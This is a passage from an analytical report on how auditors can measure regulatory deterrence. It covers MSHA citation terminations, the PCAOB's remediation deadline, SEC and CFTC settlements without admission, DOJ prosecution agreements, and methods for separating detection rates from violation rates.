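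The Commission also argued that it already publishes how long cases take. Its annual reports gave handling times for dialogues and infringement cases until 2022, but the auditors could not confirm the figures for infringement cases. For some of those cases, the "creation date" in the Commission's database was the date of the original complaint or dialogue.

### Late corrections or late inspectors

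The EU figures at least distinguish the government's delay from the Commission's. US mine safety records don't separate the mine's delay from MSHA's, which led to a dispute over the Department of Labor OIG's *MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued, Terminated, Modified, and Vacated* (2021). An MSHA inspector who cites a mine sets a deadline for correcting the hazard, and MSHA "terminates" the citation once an inspector has verified the correction.

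*MSHA OIG Audit*, by the law firm Fennemore, reports that from January 2013 to September 2019, MSHA issued 706,007 citations and safeguards (written safety requirements for a particular mine) with deadlines. It terminated 218,354 of them (31%) after the deadline, including 52,965 for "significant and substantial" violations. The inspector general concluded that miners could have been exposed to hazards for longer than necessary.

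MSHA objected that a citation can remain open after the operator has corrected the hazard. The operator has to correct the hazard by the deadline, but an inspector then has to come back and verify the correction. According to the agency's response, which the mining lawyer Brian Hendrix quotes, if an operator can't fix a hazard immediately, it closes off the area so that miners aren't exposed.

The figures mostly support MSHA on this point. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, inspectors verified 199,802 of the late cases within 13 days of the deadline. The other 18,552, or 2.6% of all citations and safeguards, waited two weeks or longer. According to the audit, inspectors didn't return in time mainly because they had many inspections to do over large areas. The 31% late rate therefore mainly reflects how quickly inspectors returned and is poor evidence that operators had stopped taking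 deadlines seriously.

But the same records can't show that operators met their deadlines. If an operator has seven days to repair a guardrail, takes 15, and the inspector returns on day 20, the citation looks the same as one for a guardrail repaired on the first day. When an operator misses a deadline without good reason, MSHA can order miners out of the affected area, a sanction the inspector general called a powerful incentive. MSHA issued just over 3,500 such orders in the period, 2,710 of them after the deadline had passed, so in at least those cases the hazard outlasted its deadline. Nobody knows how many other operators were late but finished before the inspector came back.

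The inspector's task can fairly be called overdue, because MSHA says it has a due date, but there is no proof that the operator's is. The need to travel doesn't excuse every late termination, because inspectors can close citations for faulty paperwork without visiting the mine.

The deadlines were also inconsistent. Inspectors allowed from 0 to 365 days to fix violations of a single rule on first-aid supplies. They extended more than 190 deadlines for MSHA's own convenience or for reasons the auditors thought unreasonable, sometimes after the operator had said the hazard was fixed. An inspector can avoid a late termination by setting a generous deadline, so the share of late terminations is a poor basis for comparing inspectors or districts. That share could also rise if MSHA became stricter. Ogletree Deakins later reported that operators were getting shorter deadlines and fewer extensions,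 which would increase late terminations even if everyone worked at the same speed.

Recording both when the operator reported the correction and when the inspector verified it would settle most of the dispute. MSHA agreed to cover terminations in its training but rejected the reasoning behind the recommendation to reduce late terminations. In February, AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, covered a report in which the inspector general was still urging MSHA to improve its controls over the violation process.

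### A deadline that makes criticism public

The findings at Silicon Valley Bank had no automatic consequences as they grew older, but US law sets a deadline for firms that audit public companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created, inspects these firms and at first keeps its criticisms of their quality control confidential. If a firm doesn't address a criticism to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report, the Board publishes the criticism. A firm that delays therefore risks its reputation with clients and investors.

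The rule was still in use in 2026, when the Board published previously confidential criticisms from one inspection report in March and from two more on September 1. Congress wrote the 12-month period into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. PCAOB staff kept it in their proposal for a new kind of inspection report, in slides prepared for discussion in 2026. The slides don't represent the Board's policy.

The 12 months are only part of the delay. The slides illustrate the timeline with audits of companies' 2024 accounts. The PCAOB inspects those audits between April and August 2025 and dates its report March 31, 2026. The firm then has 12 months, until March 31, 2027. Under a proposed target, the Board would decide by July 31, 2027, about two years after the inspection. In the past the Board has taken between four months and three years to decide after the firm's deadline, and if it took three years in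 this example, investors would learn of the criticism in 2030.

The Board can also give a firm more time by issuing its report late, because the firm's 12 months do not begin until the report comes out. The law sets when inspections take place but not when the PCAOB must issue the reports, according to the consultancy StoneTurn's *Responding to PCAOB State of Flux* (2021). The number of reports fell from 344 in 2011 to 46 in 2020. Ellis's *It's almost June. When will the PCAOB publish another Canadian audit inspection report?* (May 2026) reported that the PCAOB had not yet published a report on any Canadian firm that year and was far behind its usual rate.

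Under the PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*, a criticism stays confidential if the firm has made "substantial, good-faith progress", even if it can't prove that it has solved the problem. Staff consider whether the firm has made a change that addresses the criticism, how well it designed the change, whether the change is in place, and whether it works or can be expected to. For long-term changes, a firm can meet the test with diligence and clear milestones. An auditor measuring time to correction therefore shouldn't count every criticism that stays confidential as corrected.

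There is little evidence that the rule improves audits. The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff study of 34 firms, found that firms were far more likely to satisfy the Board on a first criticism than on a repeated one. Firms that failed had often repeated the same training or submitted assertions without evidence. But the study did not compare these firms with any that faced no threat of publication. The Board's decisions are also a better record of firms' efforts than of the quality of their audits, because the study found that results from later inspections did not decide the outcome. A firm with a strong plan could succeed despite bad results, and good results could not make up for a poorly designed plan.

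Inspectors have recently found far fewer deficient audits at the four largest firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a drop by chance at 1 in 14,000, but leaves open whether the firms improved, the PCAOB changed its methods, or the PCAOB became more lenient. The publication rule is an unlikely cause, because its 12-month period has not changed since Congress set it in 2002.

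## Settlements without admission

A regulator can close a case much faster when the firm agrees to settle, and firms agree more readily when they don't have to admit anything. When a case settles this way, no court decides whether a violation took place. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has relied on no-admission settlements for decades. More than 90% of cases like the SEC's end in a settlement, according to Winship and Robbennolt's *An Empirical Study of Admissions in SEC Settlements*, and very few of those settlements include an admission.

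### What each side gains

An admission can cost a firm far more than the penalty, because investors who lost money can use it as evidence when they sue. At a congressional hearing in 2012, a committee chairman said that settling without one lets a defendant avoid giving these plaintiffs "ammunition". An admission can also hurt people who didn't make it. Michael French, a lawyer for the wealthy Wyly brothers, admitted to helping hide trades offshore, and his admission came up repeatedly when the SEC took the brothers to trial.

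A firm that settles without admission has no proven violation on its record, so it can tell customers, lenders and other regulators that nobody has proved the allegations.

Settlements without admission can make a penalty record misleading. Suppose a firm faces a $10 million fine, and admitting wrongdoing would raise its chance of losing a $100 million investor lawsuit by 30 percentage points. Settling with an admission would cost the firm $40 million on average. If the regulator instead accepts $15 million and no admission, the fine is 50% higher, which raises the penalty ratio, but the firm's average total cost is $25 million lower, which weakens deterrence.

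The SEC explains in *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) that a settlement avoids the expense and risk of a trial and often lets it collect money sooner, some of which it can return to investors. In exchange, the agency gives up the chance to have a court establish the facts.

Settling can strengthen deterrence as well as weaken it. Suppose a regulator has detected 100 similar violations but has enough lawyers to try only 20. If it wins every trial and each brings a $10 million penalty, the average is $2 million per violation found. If it settles all 100 for $3 million each, the average is higher and the firms pay sooner. But a firm with a one-in-five chance of a $10 million penalty has little reason to pay $3 million, unless it believes that refusing would make it one of the 20. If firms never expect the regulator to go to trial, it will have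 to accept smaller settlements.

### What happens to repeat offenders in the record

No-admission settlements can hide repeat offending. A firm that settles similar fraud allegations in 2010, 2014 and 2018 has three settlements on its record but no established violations. When the regulator brings the third case, the firm can argue that it has never been shown to have broken the law and so shouldn't pay a repeat offender's penalty.

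An auditor will find no repeat violations at this firm by counting only admitted or proven ones, but two by counting settlements. Counting settlements is usually more accurate, since regulators seldom bring large cases without evidence. However, it also treats a firm as an offender if it settled a weak case to save legal fees. The auditor can report both numbers, since the gap between them measures how much the settlements leave undecided.

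Even when a firm makes an admission, the settlement may restrict where it can be used. Eight of the settlements with admissions in Winship and Robbennolt's study limited the admission to proceedings involving the SEC. The SEC could use it in a later case, but the wording was meant to keep it out of investors' lawsuits. A settlement can also combine hundreds of violations in a single entry, which lowers the counts of both findings and repeats.

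### Judge Rakoff and Citigroup

The SEC long let firms settle without admitting anything, but in 1972 it stopped them from settling and then denying the allegations. It didn't want to seem to be punishing conduct that had never happened. Firms had to state that they neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and they promised not to deny them publicly.

This practice came under pressure after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In 2011 the SEC accused Citigroup of misleading investors about a mortgage-related investment that the bank was betting against, and the two agreed to settle for $285 million without admission. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, refused to approve the settlement. He called the SEC's policy "hallowed by history, but not by reason" and objected that, without an admission, the court had no assurance that the orders it was supposed to issue had any basis in fact. He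 also thought the settlement would do little to deter Citigroup, which had settled with the SEC before. The settlement included a $95 million civil penalty, which he called "pocket change" for such a large bank.

In 2014 a federal appeals court overturned the decision. It held that a judge should ask whether a settlement is fair and reasonable and whether it would harm the public interest, but may not insist on proof that the allegations are true. It also held that the SEC decides whether to require an admission. Rakoff approved the settlement that August.

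Both courts had valid arguments. The appeals court was right that a settlement is a compromise, and that demanding proof would remove much of the reason to settle. But it ruled on what a judge may require, and did not decide whether firms took such settlements seriously.

By then the SEC had changed its policy. In 2012 it stopped using the "neither admit nor deny" wording for defendants who had already been convicted of the same conduct, or had admitted it, in a criminal case. In September 2013 its new chair, Mary Jo White, announced that it would seek admissions in some other cases. She had in mind cases where many investors were harmed, the conduct was especially bad, the market faced a serious risk, investors needed the facts before dealing with the firm again, or an admission would send an important message. NYU's *Admissions of Guilt to the SEC under Chair Jay Clayton* reports that White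 had accepted in an internal memorandum that June that seeking admissions might delay some settlements.

An early case involved the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader whose bets lost the bank about $6 billion. JPMorgan paid the SEC $200 million and admitted breaking securities law.

### How often the SEC obtained admissions

White said in 2016 that the policy had begun to transform the SEC's settlements. Winship and Robbennolt tested that claim by searching the agency's public releases from October 2009 through September 2017 for forms of the word "admit", and then reading the settlement agreements. They counted even brief admissions of fact but excluded follow-on proceedings, in which the SEC adds a sanction such as an industry ban after a conviction or court order.

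Fifty-eight individuals and 65 organizations made admissions in 96 settlements. Only 12 of these settlements came in the first four fiscal years. The annual number then rose to 16 in fiscal year 2014, 23 in 2015 and 27 in 2016, before falling to 18 in 2017. The policy had some effect, but admissions remained rare by any count of the cases.

| Cases in fiscal years 2014–2017 | Number | Share with an admission (84 settlements) |
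|---|---|---|
| All enforcement actions filed | 3,184 | 2.6% |
| Estimated settlements (92% of all actions filed) | 2,929 | 2.9% |
| Actions filed, without follow-on proceedings | 2,393 | 3.5% |
| Actions filed, without follow-on proceedings or cases about missing company reports | 1,914 | 4.4% |

The SEC didn't publish its total number of settlements, so the second row is based on its earlier record of settling about 92% of cases. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, because the 84 settlements include no follow-on proceedings. The true share may be slightly higher in every row, since the search would have missed court settlements the SEC never announced.

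Defendants admitted facts in all but one of the 96 settlements. In 62 (65%), they also admitted breaking the law, although critics complained that the SEC accepted admissions of fact without admissions of guilt. In 50 (52%), the defendant admitted to a state of mind, such as knowing about the misconduct or acting recklessly.

There is more support for the complaint that the SEC went after small targets under the policy, which the law professor Rosenfeld (2017) called "the revolution that wasn't". The median settlement was about $1.5 million, and 38 of the 44 smallest were with individuals. But the seven settlements over $100 million all involved companies, including JPMorgan, Credit Suisse and Merrill Lynch.

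Only eight of the 96 settlements overlapped with a class action by investors. Firms facing such lawsuits may have refused to admit anything, or the SEC may have dropped its demand for admissions in exchange for a larger penalty. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it covers only the final agreements. It also doesn't show how many of the SEC's other defendants faced class actions. Some defendants do refuse to make admissions, and White said the SEC's 2016 case against the city of Miami went to trial mainly because the city refused to make them.

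The study shows that the SEC seldom obtained admissions. It did not follow the 65 organizations to see whether they broke the rules again, so it does not show whether firms that made admissions behaved better afterward.

### Settling and then denying

In May 2026 the SEC repealed the 1972 policy. A firm can now settle, pay the penalty and publicly deny the allegations. The SEC also promised not to enforce the no-denial clauses in old settlements. It can still negotiate for admissions, but generally doesn't require them.

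The SEC gave several reasons for the change. Most federal agencies, including the Department of Justice, have no such policy and settle cases without obvious trouble. Social media had made it harder to tell public statements from private ones. Some defendants who refused to give up their right to deny the allegations might now settle. And the SEC's only remedy for a denial was to ask for the case to be reopened, which it did not know of having done since 1972.

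Like MSHA's long-unused mine-safety sanction, this record is hard to interpret without the number of qualifying cases, and nobody counted the denials.

Since the repeal, settling damages a firm's reputation less. The SEC thinks denials may do little harm, and the public may well discount what a firm says after paying a large fine. In *Once Silenced by the SEC, Now Free to Speak*, Neily (2026) makes a strong argument against the repealed policy, which is that it kept the people best placed to criticize the agency from speaking. If the SEC brings weak cases and defendants can't say so, an auditor loses a source of evidence about whether the settlements reflect real violations.

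The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, dropped its own version of the SEC policy in June, according to the Federal Register's *Rescission of Policy Relating to the Acceptance of Settlements* (2026). The Supreme Court has since declined to hear a challenge to the SEC's repealed policy, according to Law360's *Justices Turn Away Case Challenging SEC's 'Gag Rule'*.

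Admissions after the repeal will be hard to track because there will be few cases. The SEC (2026) filed 235 standalone enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, not counting 113 follow-on proceedings. At the 4.4% rate of 2014–2017, those 235 actions would produce about ten settlements with admissions. That number could easily be six one year and 15 the next by chance, so an auditor would need several years of data to detect a change in practice.

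### Agreements not to prosecute

Criminal prosecutors can also end a case without a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they charge a company but put the case on hold while it pays, cooperates and reforms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they don't file charges as long as the company keeps its promises. Companies usually have to admit the facts, so most of these agreements don't count as no-admission settlements. But the company avoids a conviction, which can do far more damage than a fine. Prosecutors became wary of that damage after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was convicted in 2002 and collapsed, and thousands of people lost their jobs.

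The number of agreements rose from four in fiscal year 2003 to 38 in 2007, then fell to 23 in 2009. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) identified 152 agreements since 1993 and found that the Department of Justice had no measure of whether they worked. Until that year the department couldn't count them reliably. When a House committee asked for every agreement since January 2003, the department supplied 76, but GAO found 99.

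GAO suggested that the department measure how often companies offended again, or how often they met the terms of their agreements. Officials and company representatives pointed out difficulties with counting repeat offenses:

- Prosecutors tailor each agreement to a particular law, so it is unclear whether a company that manipulated commodity prices and later paid bribes has repeated its offense.
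- A single employee of a large multinational may break the law despite a good compliance program.
- Prosecutors lack the staff to watch a company after its agreement ends.

The first two come from the familiar problem of defining the "same kind" of violation, and an auditor can address both by publishing the rate under a narrow and a broad definition. The third is more serious because whether a company reoffends after the agreement ends is the best evidence of whether the agreement changed it. Without monitoring, the department will learn only of the offenses that come to light in other ways.

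Compliance with an agreement's terms is easier to measure, but the result depends on how strictly prosecutors judge it. GAO knew of at least one company that had been prosecuted for violating its agreement and two whose agreements prosecutors had extended. A senior department official took the small number of violations as a sign that companies had reformed, but it could equally mean that prosecutors overlooked violations or chose not to act on them.

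The department chose this easier measure. Its first annual report on the agreements, in December 2010, counted how many had ended successfully and unsuccessfully that year, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. Under this measure, a company that kept to its agreement but committed a new crime a year after it ended would count as a success.

The department has since estimated that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal resolutions involve companies that had reached one before, according to Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Announces First Set of Revisions Strengthening Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*. That share doesn't measure how likely a company is to reoffend. If 30 companies settle in one year and five of them had settled before, the share is 17%. Those five could come from 25 companies with earlier settlements,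 a yearly reoffending rate of 20%, or from 250, a rate of 2%. Monaco's figure shows that repeat offenders are common among the companies prosecutors deal with, but no one can say how well the settlements deter until the department publishes the number of companies with earlier settlements.

Prosecutors sometimes declare an agreement breached. The law firm Davis Polk noted that two multinational companies had disclosed breach notices by the time Monaco promised "no tolerance" for companies that kept committing crimes under an agreement. The Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson received one in October 2021. It had signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2019 over bribery of foreign officials, and prosecutors said it had then failed to hand over promised documents. In March 2023 Ericsson pleaded guilty to the original charges and agreed to pay more than $206 million on top of its earlier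 penalty. The case shows other companies that prosecutors can act on a breach, but a few such cases can't show how often they let breaches pass.

Future counts will also have to include cases with no agreement. Under a department-wide policy from March 2026, prosecutors generally decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes a company that fell just short. Extreme Networks had sold networking equipment to a Russian weapons manufacturer and came forward only when press coverage was imminent. In October it received a non-prosecution agreement that required it to pay about $976,000. If prosecutors had declined the case under the policy, an auditor searching only for agreements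 would have missed it.

### A regulator that preferred to negotiate

Australia's Hayne Royal Commission, a public inquiry into misconduct by banks and other financial firms, criticized a regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), for relying too heavily on settlements. The inquiry's interim report of September 2018 found that ASIC rarely took firms to court. ASIC more often negotiated a small fine or an "enforceable undertaking", a promise that a court can enforce if the firm breaks it. In these undertakings, firms often acknowledged only that ASIC had reasonable concerns about their conduct.

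The inquiry considered the fines immaterial for large banks. Some undertakings included payments to benefit the community, but these were far smaller than the penalties ASIC could have sought in court. In the final report of February 2019, Hayne recommended that ASIC begin each case by asking whether a court should decide the consequences, instead of starting with negotiation, though it could still negotiate.

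Hayne reached this conclusion from case studies and the regulator's enforcement history, but did not calculate the share of cases settled without admission. The evidence is strongest on the size of payments, because a large bank that expects to negotiate a small payment has little reason to fear a high maximum penalty.

Going to court has its own risks, since a public defeat may deter banks less than a cheap settlement would. In 2018 the bank Westpac agreed to pay A$35 million to settle ASIC's case over its home lending, but a judge refused to approve the settlement. ASIC then went to trial and lost, and it lost again on appeal in 2020.

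### Measures an auditor could use

No oversight audit appears to have used the share of cases settled without admission as an indicator of weak deterrence, though auditors have used related measures. GAO counted prosecution agreements and calculated how much FAA lawyers reduced fines, sometimes to avoid litigation. The Labor Department's inspector general recommended a review of mine-safety settlements. Academic work on the SEC comes closest to measuring the no-admission share.

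Three measures are possible with ordinary enforcement data.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No-admission share | Settlements without any admission ÷ all settlements | Depends on whether a bare admission of fact counts |
| Reoffending after settlement | Firms with a new case within five years of settling ÷ firms that settled at least five years ago | Misses violations that nobody detects |
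| Extra reduction from settling | Penalty reduction in settled cases minus penalty reduction in litigated cases | Firms choose which cases to fight |

The share of settlements without an admission of wrongdoing is the weakest of these indicators of lost deterrence. At the SEC it has been above 90% for as long as anyone has measured it, under both strict and lenient leaders, so a high share is weak evidence that deterrence has failed. A sudden rise at a regulator that used to obtain admissions would be stronger evidence, particularly if penalties didn't rise to compensate.

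An auditor is more interested in whether firms reoffend after settling. Comparing firms that made admissions with firms that didn't could show whether admissions matter, but the SEC said it would seek them in the worst cases, so firms that made them might reoffend more often even if the admissions helped. The auditor would have to compare firms with similar violations and histories, and check that the regulator inspected both groups equally often afterward.

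Any comparison of settled and litigated penalties has to include the cases the regulator loses. Suppose it proposes $1 million in each of ten litigated cases, wins seven, and receives $900,000 in each of those. The reduction is 10% in the cases it won, but 37% across all ten, because it received $6.3 million of the $10 million it proposed. If firms that settle get 45% off, settling appears to save them an extra 35 percentage points when the auditor ignores the losses, but only eight when the auditor includes them. An eight-point discount may be reasonable for avoiding a trial, while a 35-point discount would suggest that the regulator is giving up too much to avoid one.

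## Telling weaker deterrence from better detection

All the indicators so far, from repeat findings to settlements, depend on which violations inspectors find. If inspectors get better at finding them, the record can look as if deterrence has weakened even though firms behave as before and face the same risk of a penalty. The record can also improve because inspectors have become worse at finding violations, which gives firms less to fear. An auditor therefore has to find out whether the detection rate has changed before concluding much from the other indicators.

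### How better inspections can look like failure

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 firms, and each breaks the rules once a year. Inspectors find 30 of the 100 violations, and the regulator penalizes 15. The next year, better training helps inspectors find 60, but the regulator has no more lawyers and again penalizes 15. The penalty ratio falls from 50% to 25%. Yet a firm that breaks the rules still has a 15% chance of a penalty, because d × s was 0.3 × 0.5 and is now 0.6 × 0.25.

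If the higher detection rate lasts, other indicators get worse too. The table assumes that inspectors are equally likely to catch each firm, that six of the 15 penalties each year are heavier ones for firms with findings two years in a row, and that inspectors have time to verify 30 corrections a year.

| | Detection rate of 30% | Detection rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found per year | 30 | 60 |
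| Penalty ratio, by count | 50% | 25% |
| Share of firms with a finding that have another the next year | 30% | 60% |
| Firms with findings two years in a row | 9 | 36 |
| Escalation rate | 67% | 17% |
| Findings added to the backlog per year | 0 | 30 |
| Penalties per actual violation | 15% | 15% |

Only the last row describes the firm's risk of a penalty, and the regulator can't calculate it from its own records.

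Read in reverse, the table describes a regulator whose inspectors have become less thorough. Findings fall from 60 to 30, and every indicator improves. Even if the regulator also cuts penalties from 15 to 10, its penalty ratio rises from 25% to 33%, even though a firm's chance of a penalty falls from 15% to 10%.

Penalty reductions and settlements depend less directly on detection, but they can mislead in the same way. Better-trained inspectors may find additional violations that are harder to prove. The regulator's lawyers may then accept larger cuts to proposed fines and settle more cases without an admission of wrongdoing, even though they are no more lenient than before.

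### Targeting, paper closures and missing entries

Regulators often send inspectors where they expect trouble. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms break the rules half the time and the other 900 break them 5% of the time. If inspectors visit 100 firms at random and miss nothing, they find about ten violations. If they visit the 100 worst firms instead, they find about 50. Violations found per inspection rise fivefold, though no firm has changed its behavior.

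Targeting can even make inspections appear to cause violations. Shimshack and Ward at first found that inspections of paper mills were associated with more violations, because regulators were visiting the mills they suspected. To correct for this, they used the inspection rate at other mills in the same jurisdiction that month, which reflects how active the regulator was and has little to do with its suspicions about one mill. After the correction, an inspection was followed by fewer violations over the next year.

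Closure on paper means a regulator closes a finding without checking that the firm has corrected it. This shortens the time to close, even when the auditor allows for findings that are still open. In its 1998 audit of the FAA, GAO found that the effect of enforcement was hard to assess because the FAA had not checked whether airlines and others carried out their corrective actions. One warning sign is a finding that recurs soon after the regulator closes it.

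Inspectors may also leave violations out of the record. GAO found in the same audit that many FAA inspectors did not report every problem they saw. Having to re-enter inspection results in a separate database also discouraged them from opening enforcement cases. Inspectors have a stronger reason to omit violations when their superiors judge them by the record. If headquarters ranks district offices by recurrence rates, an inspector can improve the office's rank by recording a repeat violation as a new kind of problem, or by handling it verbally and not recording it.

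Firms that report their own violations can have the same motive. Managers of French nuclear power stations must declare safety incidents to the regulator, but may hesitate if their pay depends on how many they declare, according to *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*. An auditor can check whether recorded violations dropped suddenly when a regulator started using them to judge people, and whether injuries or complaints from outsiders fell too. A cluster of findings just below the grade that triggers a sanction would also be suspicious.

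Sometimes the regulator changes what it counts. The narrower definition of formal bank findings since November 2026 and the FAA's switch to counseling both removed cases from the main enforcement record, regardless of how firms behaved. The mix of firms can also change without anyone deciding to change it. This is one of several problems with federal auditors' best-known attempt to test whether penalties deter.

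### The 2019 audit of mine penalties

MSHA issued more than $1 billion in penalties to mine operators from 2000 through 2017 and collected about 90% of that. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine Operations* (2019) criticized the agency for never measuring what the penalties achieved. MSHA officials replied that they could not easily separate the effect of fines from that of their other safety programs.

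The auditors then looked for an effect themselves and reported "no correlation between penalties paid and the safety of mine operations." Their main evidence came from 15,954 operators with severe violations. A violation counted as severe if it involved recklessness or high negligence, or if inspectors had labeled it "significant and substantial."

| | Operators that paid | Operators that did not pay |
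|---|---|---|
| Number | 11,983 | 3,971 |
| Repeated severe violations, 2000–2017 | 73% | 77% |
| Repeated them in at least five years | 38% | 37% |

The auditors concluded that penalties did not appear to deter operators after the first one. But MSHA had penalized both the operators that paid and the operators that didn't, so comparing the two groups can show only whether those that paid behaved better. Showing whether penalties deter requires a comparison with operators that MSHA did not penalize. These figures would look the same even if the threat of fines had halved violations in both groups. The sample also leaves out any operator that fines had deterred from ever committing a severe violation.

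An unpaid fine costs an operator less than a paid one, so the comparison might still show something about whether losing money deters violations. Operators that paid their fines repeated violations slightly less often. With this many operators, the gap of four percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but it is small and may come from other differences between the groups. Operators that didn't pay also faced interest, government debt collectors and, in a few cases, an order closing the mine.

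The auditors' definition of payment also makes the comparison less clear. They counted an operator as having paid only if it had paid at least 99.9% of its penalties and owed less than $1,000. An operator that had paid $995,000 of $1 million was therefore in the same group as one that had paid nothing.

The recurrence rate also does not adjust for how long an operator stayed in business or how often inspectors came. If an operator has a one-in-five chance of a severe violation each year, its chance of at least one more is 67% over the next five years and 98% over the next 17. Companies that ignored their fines may have closed sooner, giving inspectors less time to catch them again. Repeat violations per inspection hour, counted within a fixed period after each penalty, would have been a fairer measure.

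### Accident counts and injury rates

Operators that had paid more than 99% but less than 100% of their penalties had the highest average number of severe accidents, meaning deaths and permanent injuries. The 20 operators with the highest numbers of severe accidents had paid an average of 98% of their penalties. The auditors had expected operators with poor payment records to have a greater number of these accidents.

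Company size probably explains much of this. If all fines are equal, an operator that leaves one unpaid needs more than 100 fines to have paid over 99%. Since 84% of penalized operators had 100 or fewer violations in the whole period, the group that paid almost everything must have been mostly big companies. These employ more miners, so they have more accidents even when their mines are safer. An operator with 2,000 miners and ten severe accidents has five per 1,000 miners, while one with 50 miners and a single accident has 20 per 1,000. The auditors acknowledged in a footnote that their figures were not rates.

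The NPR investigation that prompted the audit had used injury rates, which account for hours worked, and had found the opposite. Mines that persistently ignored their penalties had injury rates 50% higher than mines that paid, according to MPR News. NPR examined individual mines only while they were behind on their fines. The auditors examined companies and did not say whether they counted only accidents that happened while a company was delinquent. A company that paid for 15 years and then stopped could have had all its accidents counted under one payment record.

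NPR's method was better suited to testing whether mines with unpaid fines are more dangerous. It doesn't prove that fines make mines safer, because a company running out of money may both stop paying its fines and neglect its equipment. It would help to compare the same mine before and after it stopped paying, and to compare it with mines that had similar finances.

Wes Addington, who runs a law center in the Kentucky coalfields, also objected that the auditors had combined coal mines with metal and other mines, which are less dangerous. The share of violations that inspectors labeled significant and substantial fell from 32% in 2000–2005 to 23% in 2012–2017, while the share involving recklessness or high negligence rose from 4.9% to 7%. The auditors took this as a sign that penalties had an inconsistent effect, if any. But a change in the mix of mines could also explain the fall. Suppose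 the significant-and-substantial share was always 40% at coal mines and 15% at other mines. If coal mines' share of all violations fell from 68% to 32%, the overall figure would drop from 32% to 23% even though neither kind of mine had improved.

The audit thus supports its criticism that MSHA had not measured the effect of its penalties, but it does not support the conclusion that the penalties had no effect. MSHA agreed to work with the inspector general on possible measures.

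### Research that isolates the effect of penalties

Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills avoids most of the detection problem. Because the mills reported their own discharges, the number of known violations did not automatically change with the number of inspections. Mills could have lied, but their reports did not differ significantly between months with and without an inspector present.

The researchers used 32,953 monthly records, each covering one pollutant from one discharge pipe, to estimate how the chance of a violation depended on recent fines in the same jurisdiction. They controlled for the mill's own average record, its size, the season and other factors. Nearly all of the two-thirds drop after a fine came from the effect on every mill in the jurisdiction, which they estimated at 64%. The additional effect on the fined mill was not statistically significant. Estimates for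 individual states ranged from 31% to 75%.

Simply comparing the years after a fine with other years gives almost the same answer, a 62% lower violation rate, so the result does not depend on the elaborate statistics. The existence of a fine also mattered more than its size, since violations fell by only about one more percent when a fine was 10% larger. The fines were few and came from just eight regulators, which may have become stricter in other ways at the same time.

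Anyone using the mine auditors' approach would have missed this effect. They would have seen little difference between fined and unfined mills in the same state and might have concluded that fines don't work.

Escalation is harder to study because regulators reserve it for the worst firms. The EPA labels plants with serious or repeated air pollution violations "high priority violators." From 2007 through 2013, these plants had more inspections, higher fines and more violations than other plants. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used a model of plants' decisions to separate cause from effect.

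The 2018 working paper, also titled *Escalation of Scrutiny*, describes the model in detail. It uses more than 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants. Each quarter, a plant with an open violation can invest in pollution control or wait and risk further inspections, fines and a worse status. The researchers inferred from plants' actual choices how burdensome each of these was to them, then calculated what the plants would do under different rules.

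In one case from the working paper, a Texas oil refinery had committed only minor violations until a leak in 2011 released benzene and other pollutants. The regulator gave it high-priority status, and when another minor release followed in 2012, the fine was twice as large as it would otherwise have been. The refinery made two investments in pollution control and left the status in 2013. In the simpler version of the model, the status was as bad for an average plant as a fine of $10,900 per quarter, possibly because it harms the plant's reputation, but penalty totals don't include this burden.

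According to the published version, pollution damages would rise by 164% if the EPA stopped escalating but collected the same amount in fines. To keep damages at their existing level without escalation, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519%. In the working paper, whose estimates differ slightly, the first change would also make nearly 23 times as many plants high priority violators. Making fines escalate more steeply than they do now would change little.

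These are simulations, since the EPA never abolished escalation, and they depend on plants weighing costs roughly as the model assumes. But they show that total fines can stay the same while deterrence weakens and pollution damages grow to more than two and a half times their earlier level. An auditor who tracked only total fines would miss the problem, which would be immediately visible in the escalation rate.

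### Estimating the violations that inspectors miss

Most regulators don't have monthly reports from every firm, so they need another way to estimate the detection rate. The enforcement record contains only the violation rate multiplied by the detection rate. If inspectors find violations at 15% of firms, perhaps 60% of firms break the rules and inspectors catch a quarter of them, or perhaps 20% break the rules and inspectors catch three-quarters.

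The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a way to separate weaker deterrence from better detection by comparing inspectors. He applied it to more than 1,000 reactor inspections in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989). Suppose two inspectors each visit 100 similar firms, and one finds violations at 30 while the other finds them at 15. The second inspector must be missing at least half of the violators. If the first inspector catches every violator, 30 firms in 100 break the rules. If the first catches only 75%, 40 do, and the second inspector's detection rate is 37.5%.

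The method estimates two equations together. One predicts violations from the characteristics of the firm or taxpayer, and the other predicts detection from the inspector and the difficulty of the case. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, used Internal Revenue Service (IRS) research audits of tax returns from 1982 and 1985. The average examiner detected about half of the evaded income, so Feinstein estimated the total by multiplying the detected amount by about 1.95, with a margin of error from roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

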